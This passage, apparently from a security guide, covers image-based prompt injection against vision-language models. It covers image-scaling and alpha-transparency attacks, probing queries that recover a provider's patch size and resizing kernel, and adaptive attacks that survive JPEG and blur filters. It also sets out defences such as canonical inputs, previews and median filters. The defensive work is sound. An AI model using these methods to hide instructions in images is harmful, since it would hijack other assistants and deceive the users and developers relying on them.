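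The server doesn't send the resized image back, so the developer has to ask the model whether each version looks black, grey or white. A model probably can't distinguish grey levels of 128 and 143, but it has a fair chance of detecting that two versions are grey and two are black. This is enough to tell a narrow kernel from a wide one, the difference that matters most for aliasing. A sharp edge can help distinguish the wide kernels from each other, because bicubic leaves a halo and area averaging doesn't, but the model may miss the halo.

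The developer also needs a control, because the model might misjudge plain grey areas in general. They can shrink the patterns on their own machine with each candidate kernel and send the small versions, which the server should not resize. The provider most likely uses the kernel whose small versions get answers closest to those for the large originals.

### Recovering sizes from counting errors

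Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, recovered patch sizes and resizing rules from the models' wrong answers alone. They showed the model a 6 × 6 grid of squares, each coloured at random from a set of eight colours, and asked how many rows and columns the grid had. People can answer this at a glance. The models were often right too, but their accuracy dropped sharply at certain square sizes.

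The drops come from the way a model divides an image into patches. If each square is a whole number of patches wide, every border between squares falls between patches, so each patch contains a single colour. At other sizes, many patches straddle a border, which gives the model edges to count.

For a model that keeps small images at their original size, the spacing between drops in accuracy equals the patch size. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell at square sizes of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, so its patches measure 14 pixels. Hu and colleagues tested each possible spacing by comparing the accuracy at its multiples with the accuracy elsewhere, then shuffling the results many times to see how often chance produced an equally large drop. For GPT-4.1-mini, a spacing of 16 pixels had a p-value of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the next best candidate.

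#### When the server resizes everything to one size

GPT-4o showed no regular drops in the first test. The researchers suspected that its server resized every image to the same dimensions, which changed the size of the squares before the model divided the image into patches. They placed the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is L pixels wide and the server resizes it to S pixels, a square of D pixels becomes D × S/L pixels wide. The borders disappear when that width is a multiple of the patch size P, so the drops should be

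T(L) = PL/S

pixels apart. On a canvas of 448 pixels, the drops were 14 pixels apart, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. The formula then predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the measurements matched all three.

This gives only the ratio of image size to patch size. A server that resizes to 448 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches would produce the same drops as one that resizes to 512 and uses 16-pixel patches. To decide between them, Hu and colleagues used a consistency test. If the server resizes everything to 512 pixels, an image that the researchers have already resized to 512 should need no further change, and the model should usually give the same answer as for the original. Resizing the image to the wrong size first means it gets resized twice, which changes more answers.

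They compared the candidates in pairs, using 1,200 images for each pair. Between 512 and 448, only the 512-pixel version matched the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version in 109. The other 771 were ties, which they ignored. The test statistic is

z = (320 − 109) / √(320 + 109) ≈ 10.2

and they required about 3.1 to declare a winner. The 512-pixel version also beat the other two candidates clearly, while no comparison among the three losers exceeded 1.2.

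| Model | Resizing that the researchers inferred | Patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | Depends on the input's size | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Depends on the input's size | 16 |
| GPT-4o | Always to 512 × 512 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Depends on the input's size | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Depends on the input's size | 14 |

A full run used about 40 square sizes with 1,200 images each, or 48,000 queries. The drops were visible with about 200 images per size, or 8,000 queries. According to Hu and colleagues, a run of that size typically costs $10 to $50.

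#### How far the results go

Anyone can check the Qwen results against the public configuration files. For Claude and GPT-4.1-mini, the patch sizes that Hu and colleagues found are exactly half those in the providers' documentation, which gives 28 pixels for Anthropic and 32 for OpenAI. The results fit the documentation if both models merge patches in groups of 2 × 2, as Qwen does. This is plausible, but neither company confirms it in its image guide.

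Hu and colleagues' experiment put GPT-4o's input size at 512 by 512 pixels. They mostly used "low" detail, for which OpenAI's current guide gives a flat price but no dimensions. OpenAI's rule for "high" detail allows much larger images, so a developer should not assume that GPT-4o always receives 512 by 512 pixels.

The researchers recovered Claude's patch size but learned nothing about how Anthropic's server shrinks a large photo, which is the case that matters most for image-scaling attacks. The grids with the reported drops were at most about 500 pixels wide, and the server does not shrink images that small.

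### What experiments cannot establish

None of these methods recovers the full calculation. Hu and colleagues' method gives the sizes but not the kernel. Test patterns can narrow down the kernel, but two libraries may round or treat borders differently without changing the model's description of a striped image. Even if a local copy of the server's resizing passes every test, it may not produce exactly the pixels the model received, though it will probably reveal a hidden picture or a line of text.

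The results may also depend on the test images. Hu and colleagues used square images and assumed that the server doesn't crop them. They suggest testing that assumption by placing short strings of text within a few pixels of each edge and asking the model to read them. If the server crops according to an image's content, or chooses its resizing at random, their method may find no stable pattern. In that case, they recommend reporting the preprocessing as unidentifiable.

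When a model fails to read a small word, the server may have blurred the word or the model may have misread it. Repeating the question reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model is consistently bad at the task. A control image at the final size can distinguish blurring by the server from misreading by the model.

### When the answer expires

What a developer learns applies only to the configuration tested, at the time of the test. Switching models can change how an input is processed. An image of 900 by 450 pixels uses about 800 tokens on Amazon's first Nova models and 515 on Nova 2 Lite, although AWS describes nearly the same resizing rule for both. Providers also revise their rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide estimated an image's tokens by dividing its pixel count by 750, which gave about 1,334 for a 1,000 by 1,000 image. The current patch rule gives 1,296.

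The model can also change without the developer editing the request. Some services switch to a fallback model when the first one is unavailable or declines a request, and that model may belong to a different tier. The same model may also have different limits on different cloud platforms. Anthropic, for example, accepts images of up to 10 MB on its own API but only 5 MB on Amazon Bedrock. The providers' image guides don't discuss regions, so a developer who moves an application to another region should test it again.

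A kernel can even change by mistake. SemanticDiff's *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor* records such a case in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library. After developers reorganised the code, one part passed the kernel as "resample", but the resizing function still expected "interpolation". The function ignored the argument without raising an error and defaulted to bilinear. This changed the values passed to SmolVLM, a small open model, by about 0.36. The image size would have stayed the same, so a test that checked only dimensions would have missed the fault.

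### A small scheduled test

A developer can catch many such changes with about a dozen fixed images. The application should store the exact files, since creating them anew each time could introduce changes of its own. A useful set contains:

- a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot and the A4 scan, whose token counts reveal a change of tier or size rule
- the four striped images, to detect a change from a narrow kernel to a wide one or the reverse
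- a page with short strings at all four edges, to detect cropping
- a page of text that is only just legible after the expected resizing, to detect additional blur

The test can run once a day and whenever someone changes the model, platform, region or image settings. It should use the same settings as the live application, because a test with "high" detail doesn't show how the provider handles requests that use "auto". For each run, the developer records the date, the settings, the token counts, the answers and the model name that the API returns.

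Token counts should hardly vary, so a difference of more than one token justifies an alarm. Answers vary more and need more tolerance. Suppose the model normally reads a test string correctly 95% of the time and is asked to read it 20 times in each run. It will get 15 or fewer right by chance in about 0.26% of runs. If the test runs daily, an alarm set at 15 correct answers or fewer would go off without cause about once a year. A higher threshold would catch smaller changes but produce more false alarms.

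A daily test can miss a fallback that affects only some requests, so the application can also compare the token count of every live request with the count it predicted. This needs no extra model calls. Neither check can detect a change that leaves the token counts and the answers to the test questions the same, such as a switch between two similar wide kernels.

### Does secrecy protect users?

Hu and colleagues treat preprocessing details as secrets worth protecting, and they have some evidence that knowing them helps attackers. They made tiny changes to 1,000 photos to get a model to describe a different object. Without the exact preprocessing rules, the attack succeeded on 78.5% of the photos with GPT-4o and 13.5% with Claude 3.7. When they designed the changes around the rules they had recovered for each model, success rose to 86.5% and 18.5%. The photos designed for GPT-4o fooled Claude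 in only 4.5% of cases, so an attacker can target one model and leave another largely unaffected.

The gains are modest, and on GPT-4o most of the attack worked without the secret. The attack also used small pixel changes, which depend less on resizing than a hidden message does. Secrecy should hinder an image-scaling attack more, because the attacker needs to know the resizing kernel. But Trail of Bits identified the kernels of several products from the outside, and an attacker has to do this only once to attack every user of the same service.

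*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) appears to offer stronger evidence against relying on secrecy. It describes a program that adds noise to a large image, sends it to the model, scores the answer and adjusts the noise, without using knowledge of the model's internals. Zeeshan and Satti report that one search method succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, after an average of 12.5 API calls, and another in 91 of 100, after an average of 15.8. If those numbers held for hidden instructions in general, an attacker could overcome a secret kernel within minutes.

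The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images. According to the published algorithm, the program shrinks the image before sending it, so the researchers chose the kernel themselves and didn't have to deal with an unknown one on Google's server. They also defined success loosely, as either an injected prompt or any "adversarial goal", and the success rates are identical to the rates at which the model gave an unintended classification or response. Changing the model's answer to "What content is shown?" is much easier than getting it to follow a hidden instruction.

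Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but neither figure appears in the results. The simpler search method needed 23.4 rounds on average, and the algorithm calls the model in every round, yet the paper reports only 12.5 calls per trial. Success was also about the same for nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack works across resizing methods, but it could equally mean that the noise disrupted the model and the resizing contributed little. They did not test random noise of the same strength to rule that out.

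The better argument against secrecy is that it hinders defenders more than attackers. An attacker can experiment until one image works, but a developer who wants to show users what the model will receive needs the right kernel every time and has to repeat the measurements after every change. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish the dimensions, which an attacker also needs, so publishing the kernel too would reveal little that Trail of Bits' method couldn't recover.

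Hu and colleagues propose that providers vary their preprocessing at random, which would protect users better than keeping a fixed rule secret. An attacker could then no longer tune an image to one exact calculation. But developers couldn't predict the preprocessing either, so they could get an accurate preview only if the provider returned the processed image.

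## How can an application fix and record the exact input it sends?

The application can shrink each image to fit the model's limits before sending it. The provider then has no reason to resize the image, so the developer doesn't need to reproduce the provider's resizing. The shrunken image is the canonical input, a single normalised version that the application shows, checks, records and sends. The application uses the uploaded file again only if it has to make a new canonical input.

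### From the upload to the canonical input

The procedure has thirteen steps, and each one removes a way for the user's view, the model's input and the developer's records to differ:

| Step | What the application does | Mismatch it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | Downloads the file once and keeps those bytes | A web server gives the provider a different image |
| 2. Decode | Opens the file in a sandbox with one fixed library | Two libraries read the same file differently |
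| 3. Orient | Rotates the pixels and deletes the orientation tag | The user sees an upright page and the model a sideways one |
| 4. Choose a frame | Keeps the first frame of an animation | The user watches an animation and the model receives a still |
| 5. Flatten | Blends transparent areas onto a stated background | The picture changes with the background behind it |
| 6. Convert colour | Produces standard 8-bit red, green and blue values | A viewer applies a colour profile that the server ignores |
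| 7. Resize | Uses a named kernel in a fixed library version | The server shrinks the image with an unknown kernel |
| 8. Re-encode | Saves the pixels as a PNG | Lossy compression changes the image after the resize |
| 9. Hash | Computes a digital fingerprint of the file | Another component alters the file unnoticed |
| 10. Check | Confirms the size and runs any filters | The image breaks the model's limits or the application's rules |
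| 11. Show | Displays this file to the user | The preview comes from the original upload |
| 12. Send | Puts the same bytes in the API request | The provider fetches the image a second time |
| 13. Log | Records the hash and, where justified, the file | The records contain only the upload |

The order of these steps matters because resizing an image before flattening it, for example, could mix colours stored in invisible pixels into the visible pixels next to them.

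Downloading a file from a web address is risky because an attacker can supply the address of a server inside the company's network. The process that fetches files should therefore have no access to internal systems. The decoder should run in a sandbox with no network access and strict limits on memory and time. A small compressed file can expand to billions of pixels, so the application should read the dimensions from the file's header and reject oversized images before decoding them.

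Re-encoding an image from only its decoded pixels discards everything else in the file. This protects against polyglots, files that are valid in two formats and may open differently in different programs. Trail of Bits lists polyglots as a subject for future research on these attacks. Re-encoding also removes the location that many phones store in photos. According to Anthropic, Claude receives no metadata from an image, but any metadata left in the file is still sent to the company's servers.

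Providers differ in how they treat rotated pictures and animations. Anthropic's server corrects an image's orientation. OpenAI says its models don't process metadata and may misread rotated text, but its guide doesn't specify whether the server applies the orientation tag first. An application that rotates the pixels itself and deletes the tag doesn't depend on what the server does. Anthropic uses only the first frame of an animation, which a person might see for a fraction of a second, while OpenAI accepts only GIFs without animation. An application can keep the first frame if it also shows that frame to the user, or it can reject animations.

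### Transparent pixels

PNG and several other formats can store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A viewer blends the pixel with whatever lies behind it:

seen = α × stored + (1 − α) × background

Suppose a pixel has a stored brightness of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an alpha of 0.2. In a web browser with a white background, it appears as 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82, a light grey. On the mid-grey background of Preview, the standard Mac image viewer, it appears as 0.49. A program that discards alpha reads 0.1, which is nearly black.

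In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) used this difference to show people one picture and AI systems another. Of the 80 open-source vision models and 20 cloud services they examined, 98 discarded alpha. The other two, Google's Bard and Cloud Vision API, blended the picture with a black or white background. The attack requires no resizing or knowledge of the particular model. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed limit of 75 where people saw 20.

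Two earlier papers had described the same weakness. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) explains that the technique works because many vision systems ignore an image's alpha channel or flatten it away. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that sixteen systems were vulnerable. Google's Gemini, for instance, described a hidden mushroom cloud instead of the satellite photo that a person would see.

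The attack works only in grey parts of an image, because alpha changes a pixel's brightness but not the balance between red, green and blue. It can still affect most printed documents, receipts and X-rays. All these tests are at least a year and a half old, and the services may have changed since. Anthropic's and OpenAI's image guides don't specify how their servers handle transparency.

After step 5 the flattened image has no alpha channel, so the user and the model get the same pixels. White is a sensible default background because browsers use it, but white text on a transparent background disappears when the application flattens it onto white. The preview shows this loss, and the application can then offer a darker background.

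Xia and Chen also built a detector. It compares the stored brightness values with those that appear on each of 256 backgrounds, from black to white, and raises an alarm if the two sets overlap by less than 5%. It correctly classified all 1,000 attack images and all 1,000 harmless images. But the harmless images were random PNGs from the web, and an opaque PNG looks the same on every background, so the result may be weak evidence about false alarms on artwork with real transparency. A scanned signature in thin black lines on a transparent background would probably trigger the detector. Even without an attacker, the model may receive such a signature as a solid black rectangle if a program discards its alpha. Flattening prevents that mistake too.

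### A worked example

Suppose a user uploads a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot from a 4K monitor to an application that uses a Claude model in the high-resolution tier. At full size, the screenshot would need 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches, over twice the tier's limit. Anthropic's published function finds the largest width that fits while keeping the proportions, and returns 2,576 by 1,449 pixels.

With 28-pixel patches, a width of 2,576 pixels gives exactly 92 columns, and a height of 1,449 gives 51.75 rows, which rounds up to 52. The image uses 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, exactly the maximum, and its width is also the longest side the tier allows. The scaling ratio is just under 1.5, and the smaller image has 45% of the original's pixels. At Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, it costs about 1.9 cents to process.

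Anthropic's sample code calls Pillow's resizing function without naming a kernel, so Pillow uses its default. A developer should name the kernel and pin the library version so that an update can't silently change the pixels. In the abstract for a conference talk on image inputs, AI security engineer Reddy (2026) also recommends keeping these transformations fixed and warns that much image code leaves anti-aliasing off by default.

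Saving without loss can make the file too large. The resized screenshot contains 11.2 million bytes of pixel data before compression. Anthropic's limit of 10 MB per image applies after base64 encoding, which writes the file as text and makes it a third larger, so the PNG must stay below about 7.5 MB. Screenshots with large plain areas usually fit, but a detailed photo of the same dimensions may not. On Amazon Bedrock, the PNG can be only 3.75 MB. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic raised the maximum size of a whole request from 32 MB to 128 MB on 28 October. This helps applications that send many images, but each image still has to meet its own limit.

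If the PNG is too large, the application can reduce the dimensions further or save a high-quality JPEG. If it saves a JPEG, that file becomes the canonical input, and the checks and the preview have to use it. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds, and advises developers to inspect the images they actually send.

### Making the API refuse to resize

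The server leaves the canonical input unchanged only if the developer's size rule matches the model's limit. If someone switches the application to a standard-tier model, the server shrinks the screenshot again, to 1,456 by 819 pixels. Developers can prevent silent resizing with an Anthropic setting, by adding a "transformations" field to the image and setting "oversized_image" to "error". The server then responds to an oversized image with an error giving the largest dimensions that would fit.

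This check fails closed, meaning it refuses an input when the check fails or can't be completed. If the server can't determine the image's dimensions, it rejects the image too. When a request names several models, such as a main model and a fallback, the image has to fit all of them.

The setting has exact limits, according to Anthropic:

- The server still pads the image, converts its format and corrects its orientation.
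- The setting applies to one image at a time, and the default is to shrink. An image without the setting has no protection.
- The server checks images from web addresses and stored files only after fetching them, and the error message doesn't identify which one failed.
- The developer can't use the setting for the pages of a PDF, which the server turns into images at sizes of its own.
- It doesn't override other limits, such as the maximum of 8,000 pixels per side.

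The canonical input needs little processing on the server because its pixels are already upright, opaque and in a standard format. Padding adds rows at the bottom of the example screenshot, increasing its height from 1,449 to 1,456 pixels, and discards nothing. However, the setting checks only dimensions, so it can't detect a fault in the server's format conversion.

In its error message, Anthropic suggests either making the image smaller or changing the setting to "downsize". An application that automatically retries with "downsize" would weaken the check, because the API would then resize the image silently. The application should instead make a new canonical input from the original upload at the reported size, then repeat the check and show the user the new image, because the user approved different pixels.

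The application can also detect the problem before running the model by calling Anthropic's token-counting service, which applies the same setting, but only to images embedded in the request.

### When the provider has no such setting

With OpenAI's models, the application can calculate in advance whether the server would shrink an image, and refuse to send it if so. The 2,576 by 1,449 screenshot needs 81 × 46 = 3,726 of OpenAI's 32-pixel patches. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-6 Astra leaves it unchanged with "original" detail but shrinks it with "high" detail, which allows only 2,500 patches. The application should therefore set the detail level explicitly.

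The application can then compare the token count in the response with its prediction. OpenAI multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 for billing, so the screenshot should add about 4,472 tokens. The count arrives after the model has read the image, but the application can still hold back the answer and any tool calls until it confirms that the numbers match. An application that displays answers word by word would have to delay the display.

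This approach doesn't work well for Gemini, because Google doesn't publish any pixel dimensions at which its server is certain to leave an image unchanged. The application can still produce and record a canonical input, but it should label the preview as approximate. Keeping the canonical input small also helps, since it lowers the server's scaling ratio. For decisions that depend on exact pixels, a developer can choose a provider with a published size rule or run an open-weight model and its preprocessing themselves.

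### The resize can reveal the message

Resizing an image in the application doesn't make the resize safe, because it may still reveal hidden text. The model will then receive that text as clearly as if the server had shrunk the image. Masked text gets through even when the resize uses a wide kernel.

The developer now has the revealed text in a file on their own machine, so a person can look at it, OCR software can read it and a filter can reject it. An application that produces a canonical input without examining it keeps a better record of attacks but does little to prevent them.

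Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions. If the limit is strict enough that no image needs resizing, an aliasing attack can't work. In the high-resolution tier, a limit of 2,576 pixels per side would let a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot through unchanged but reject the 4,032 by 3,024 phone photo of the restaurant receipt. Users would probably shrink such photos in another program, and the developer wouldn't know which resampling kernel it used, but users could look at the result before uploading it.

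For large images that matter, the application can cut the image into tiles instead of shrinking it. The 4K screenshot divides into four tiles of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each tile uses 2,691 tokens, for a total of 10,764, which is 2.25 times as many as the resized version. The tiles should overlap slightly so that no line of text falls on a cut, which slightly increases the total. Anthropic advises putting a short label before each image when a request contains several, and the application can use these labels to tell the model how the tiles fit together.

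### Do people notice what a preview shows?

If the application transforms an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing a preview, even in command-line and API tools. A command-line program can open the canonical file in an image viewer and wait for the user to confirm.

There seems to be no published study of whether users notice a hidden message in such a preview. Participants in Quiring and colleagues' study recognised hidden content when it was visible, but the researchers had asked them to look at each picture and describe it. A user filing an expense report will probably look less carefully.

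Xia and Chen tested their transparency attack on 20 people recruited through a university campus. All of them identified the harmless picture, and none noticed anything odd. This result supports showing the canonical input, because careful inspection of the original would not have helped. The study doesn't show how people would react to the version the model received.

Research on deceptive websites gives some indirect reason for caution. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers added dark patterns (designs that push people into choices against their interests) to websites that participants were using. Only four participants (13.8%) said they had suspected the researchers of planting them. One participant had noticed many pop-ups and privacy notices but considered them normal. People may likewise mistake an extra line of text in a preview for part of the document.

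A direct test of previews could borrow its design from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an AI agent, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. The preview test could show each participant both ordinary and manipulated images, also without revealing its purpose, and measure how many people stop the upload.

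Until such evidence exists, a developer should expect users to notice a changed subject in a preview, such as a sheep that has become a wolf, more often than a faint sentence at the bottom of a page. The preview should let the user view the canonical file at its actual size, since a browser that shrinks it to fit the window shows a different version. The application can also list any text that OCR finds and highlight areas that differ from the upload. It probably shouldn't ask users to confirm every image, because people who approve dozens of harmless pictures a day are likely to stop looking.

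### Pipelines without a user

In some applications, nobody uploads the image or waits for the answer. An expense system might read receipts from an email inbox overnight, or a coding agent might open a picture in a repository. Such a system can still create the canonical input and run every automatic check, but there is no user to look at the preview.

The safest rule is to hold an image for human review if any check fails, takes too long or returns an unclear result. The reviewer should see the canonical input next to the original, because the original alone may look harmless. If a system processes 10,000 images a day and its checks wrongly stop 1% of them, people must review 100 harmless images daily. Developers can reduce that number by accepting fewer formats, rejecting transparency and animation, and setting a size limit that makes resizing unnecessary.

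Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to catch a single hostile file, because a person who looks at 1% of all images has a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling is more useful for finding ordinary faults, such as a software update that blurs every receipt.

### How much detail does the model need?

Shrinking an image can make the model's answers worse even without an attacker. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions about images, with each image reduced to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.3% at the smallest size to 54.8% at 784 pixels, and then only to 56.7% at the largest.

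More pixels didn't always help. Qwen2.5-VL scored 60.7% at 1,008 pixels and 58.6% at 1,120, though part of that small difference may be due to chance. The effect of size also varied widely by task, and was very small for some kinds of question. These are older models, and the largest test images were much smaller than the 2,576 pixels in the example, so the results can't show what a current model loses in that resize.

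*CARES* (Kimhi, Shabtay et al., 2025) uses a small AI model to choose the size of each image according to the question. A dog's breed is usually clear in a small picture, but reading the name on its collar takes more pixels. With GPT-4o, this cut costs by an average of 47% across five benchmarks, and the scores on four of them changed by less than half a percentage point. On the fifth, OCRBench, which tests reading text, the score fell from 77.0% to 74.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on questions about charts fell more, from 87.4% to 83.6%.

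Losses on text and charts matter for an expense tracker, where one missing digit can change the amount. The developer can measure the loss by running a few hundred real receipts with known totals at both the canonical size and the largest size the model accepts. If the smaller version causes more errors, cropping out the background before resizing may fix this without using more tokens. The cropped image then has to go through the same checks and preview.

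Li and colleagues also raised accuracy on small images with super-resolution, software that enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail. Using it to produce a canonical input is risky because it may fill in a plausible but wrong digit on a receipt.

### What to keep in the log

If someone later disputes an answer, the uploaded file may not show why the model gave it. Reddy recommends logging the processed pixels the model received rather than the stored file. A developer using a provider's API can't get the pixels that the server's last step produces. The canonical input is the closest available version, and with Anthropic's error setting, the server should only have padded or converted it.

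For each request, the log should contain:

- the hashes of the upload and the canonical input
- the dimensions, library version, kernel and background colour
- the requested model and the one that answered
- the predicted and reported token counts
- the results of the checks, and who approved the preview

These entries take little space and contain no images. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a particular file is the one the application sent, but nobody can rebuild the image from the hash. Hashes aren't fully anonymous, because anyone with access to the log and a copy of an image can calculate the image's hash and search the log for it.

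An investigator needs the image to see what the model received. The application could keep only the upload and repeat the processing steps later, but that works only while the old library versions still run. The hash would reveal any difference in the result. Storing the canonical input is more reliable, but it creates a second collection of receipts, identity documents or medical images that someone could steal. At 5 MB each, 10,000 images a day also take up 1.5 TB a month.

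A reasonable compromise is to keep the text entries for a long time and the images for a few weeks, or longer if an image failed a check or led to a sensitive action. Developers should encrypt the images and give fewer people access to them than to the ordinary logs.

Deleting an image from the application's log doesn't delete the provider's copy. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for some of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. So a developer who promises users immediate deletion has to check the provider's retention rules for every model the application can use, including fallbacks.

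## Can filtering remove a hidden message from an image?

A canonical input fixes what the model receives, but it may still contain a message hidden in the upload. A filter alters the image in a way that is meant to destroy any such message, without first checking whether there is one. Quiring and colleagues prefer this to detection alone, because an application that detects an attack still has to handle the rejected image. But filtering also alters every harmless image.

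Each filter works only under certain conditions:

| Filter | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Area averaging and other anti-aliased resizing | Gives all the original pixels some weight in the small image | The message depends on a small share of the pixels |
| Selective median filter | Replaces each pixel that the resize will use with the median of its neighbours | The developer knows which pixels the resize uses, and the attacker has left most of the neighbours alone |
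| Selective random filter | Replaces each of those pixels with a neighbour picked at random | As for the median filter, if the application can also tolerate some noise |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with those around it | The message is finer than the blur, and the content that matters is coarser |
| JPEG recompression | Rounds off fine detail in small blocks of pixels | The message consists of detail that the rounding removes |
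| Random resizing and padding | Slightly changes the image's size and position | The attack needs one exact size and position |
| Generative purification | Adds noise to the image and has an image generator remove it | The generator restores the real content but not the manipulation |

### Rebuilding the pixels that a resize depends on

Anyone who knows the resampling kernel and the final size can work out which pixels determine the small image. Attackers change some of these pixels, and the selective median filter by Quiring and colleagues repairs them by estimating their original values from the pixels that the resize ignores.

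Suppose nearest neighbour shrinks a row of 12 light pixels to 3 by copying positions 2, 6 and 10. An attacker has set those three to 20, which is nearly black:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 199 | **20** | 198 | 200 | 201 | **20** | 200 | 199 | 203 | **20** | 202 | 200 |

Without a filter, the small row is 20, 20, 20. To repair position 6, the filter uses the pixels up to four positions away on each side, matching the scaling ratio. It leaves out positions 2, 6 and 10 because the attacker may control them. Sorted, the other six values are 198, 199, 200, 200, 201 and 203. Their median is 200, so the filter writes 200 into position 6. The same steps give 199.5 for position 2 and 200 for position 10, so the small row comes out light.

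Area averaging would turn positions 5 to 8 into a single pixel of 155. The black pixel still counts for a quarter of the average, so this method can leave faint traces of an attack in the small image. To keep position 6 at 20 despite the median filter, the attacker would also have to darken four of its six neighbours, which someone looking at the full-size row would probably notice.

The filter makes the same change when nobody has attacked the image. If position 6 is dark because a thin printed line runs through it, the filter erases the line.

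The selective random filter copies a random pixel from the same neighbourhood. It is faster at high scaling ratios because it doesn't have to compare all the neighbours. Both filters require the exact kernel and final size, so a developer can use them before a resize in their own application, but not reliably before a provider's resize whose settings are unpublished.

### Results on image classifiers

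Quiring and colleagues tested the filters in 2020 on photos from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. They hid a second photo in each of 600 photos, at scaling ratios from 2 to 10, and passed the resized images to the classifier VGG19. They then filtered the images whose attacks had worked, and with either filter, none of them produced the label the attacker wanted.

| | Median filter | Random filter |
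|---|---|---|
| Attack images with the original photo's label restored | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Harmless images with an unchanged label | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

The ranges cover different libraries and resizing methods. Both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour resizing, but only about a tenth as long as the classifier.

The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Against the median filter, the attacker changes enough neighbouring pixels to move the median to the desired value. This worked only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left clear marks. Quiring and colleagues' proof that this attack is optimal assumes that the neighbourhoods don't overlap, but in the actual filter they do. So a better attack might exist, although it would have to be much better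 to stay invisible.

The experiment provides little evidence about filtering documents. A classifier can still recognise a dog after a filter erases a few thin lines, but an expense tracker can't recover a decimal point that the filter has erased.

Changing an image's size can break an aliasing attack without cleaning the image. Lohn hid photos so that they would appear at 299 by 299 pixels, then gave the same files to a classifier that shrank them to 224 by 224. The classifier never recognised the hidden photos, but scattered pixels from them remained and reduced its accuracy on the visible photos to 34.3%, compared with 71.3% on clean photos. Lohn's defence was to turn on anti-aliasing, which raised accuracy to 67.7%.

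Filtering the whole image has a weaker record. In a test in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), median filtering barely helped ordinary classifiers resist attacks that make small pixel changes. It worked well with classifiers trained on such attacks, but a developer who uses a provider's model can't retrain it. *Adversarial RAW* (2022), which studies scaling attacks on unprocessed camera sensor data, also questions the reliability of average and median filtering. It argues that a defence should restore the manipulated points without damaging the clean ones.

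### Results on vision-language models

Recent tests mostly concern small pixel changes rather than hidden pictures. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, used such changes to make a model answer a different question from the one the user asked. If the user asks whether a photo contains cutlery, for example, the model might name an animal that isn't there.

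They calculated the changes on one open model, a version of MiniGPT-4, and tested the images on that model and four others. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | ImageNet | TextVQA (photos with text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| Random rotation by up to 15° | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
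| JPEG at quality 75 | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |

SmoothVLM makes five copies of the image, blacks out a random 20% of the pixels in each, and takes a majority vote among the model's five answers. It did best by far, but it needs five model calls per image, and blacking out pixels could easily damage small print.

Random resizing and rotation each prevented roughly two thirds or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so Yang and colleagues' description of this protection as limited seems harsh. A better reason for caution is that the attacker wasn't fully adaptive. The researchers designed the changes to survive some image transformations, but they used the same images against every defence instead of redesigning them for each one. The five models tested are also old. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the same images succeeded only 8% to 26% of the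 time without any defence, depending on the dataset. The defence results also don't include the models' accuracy on harmless images, so they can't show how much the defences reduce it.

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests newer models and includes an attacker who prepares for filters. The attack was meant to make Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick describe a picture as something else. On average, it succeeded in 49% of cases without a filter, 45% with JPEG compression and 41% with blur. The researchers then optimised the attack over randomly transformed copies of each image, a method called expectation over transformation. Success rose to 53% with JPEG and 51% with blur, slightly above the original attack's rate without a filter.

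The comparison doesn't give the improved attack's success rate without the filters, so they may still have weakened it. Preparation also didn't help an older method, M-Attack, which stayed at 38% with JPEG and 35% with blur despite the paper's claim that all methods improved substantially. Still, a developer shouldn't count on JPEG or blur to stop an attacker who has prepared for them.

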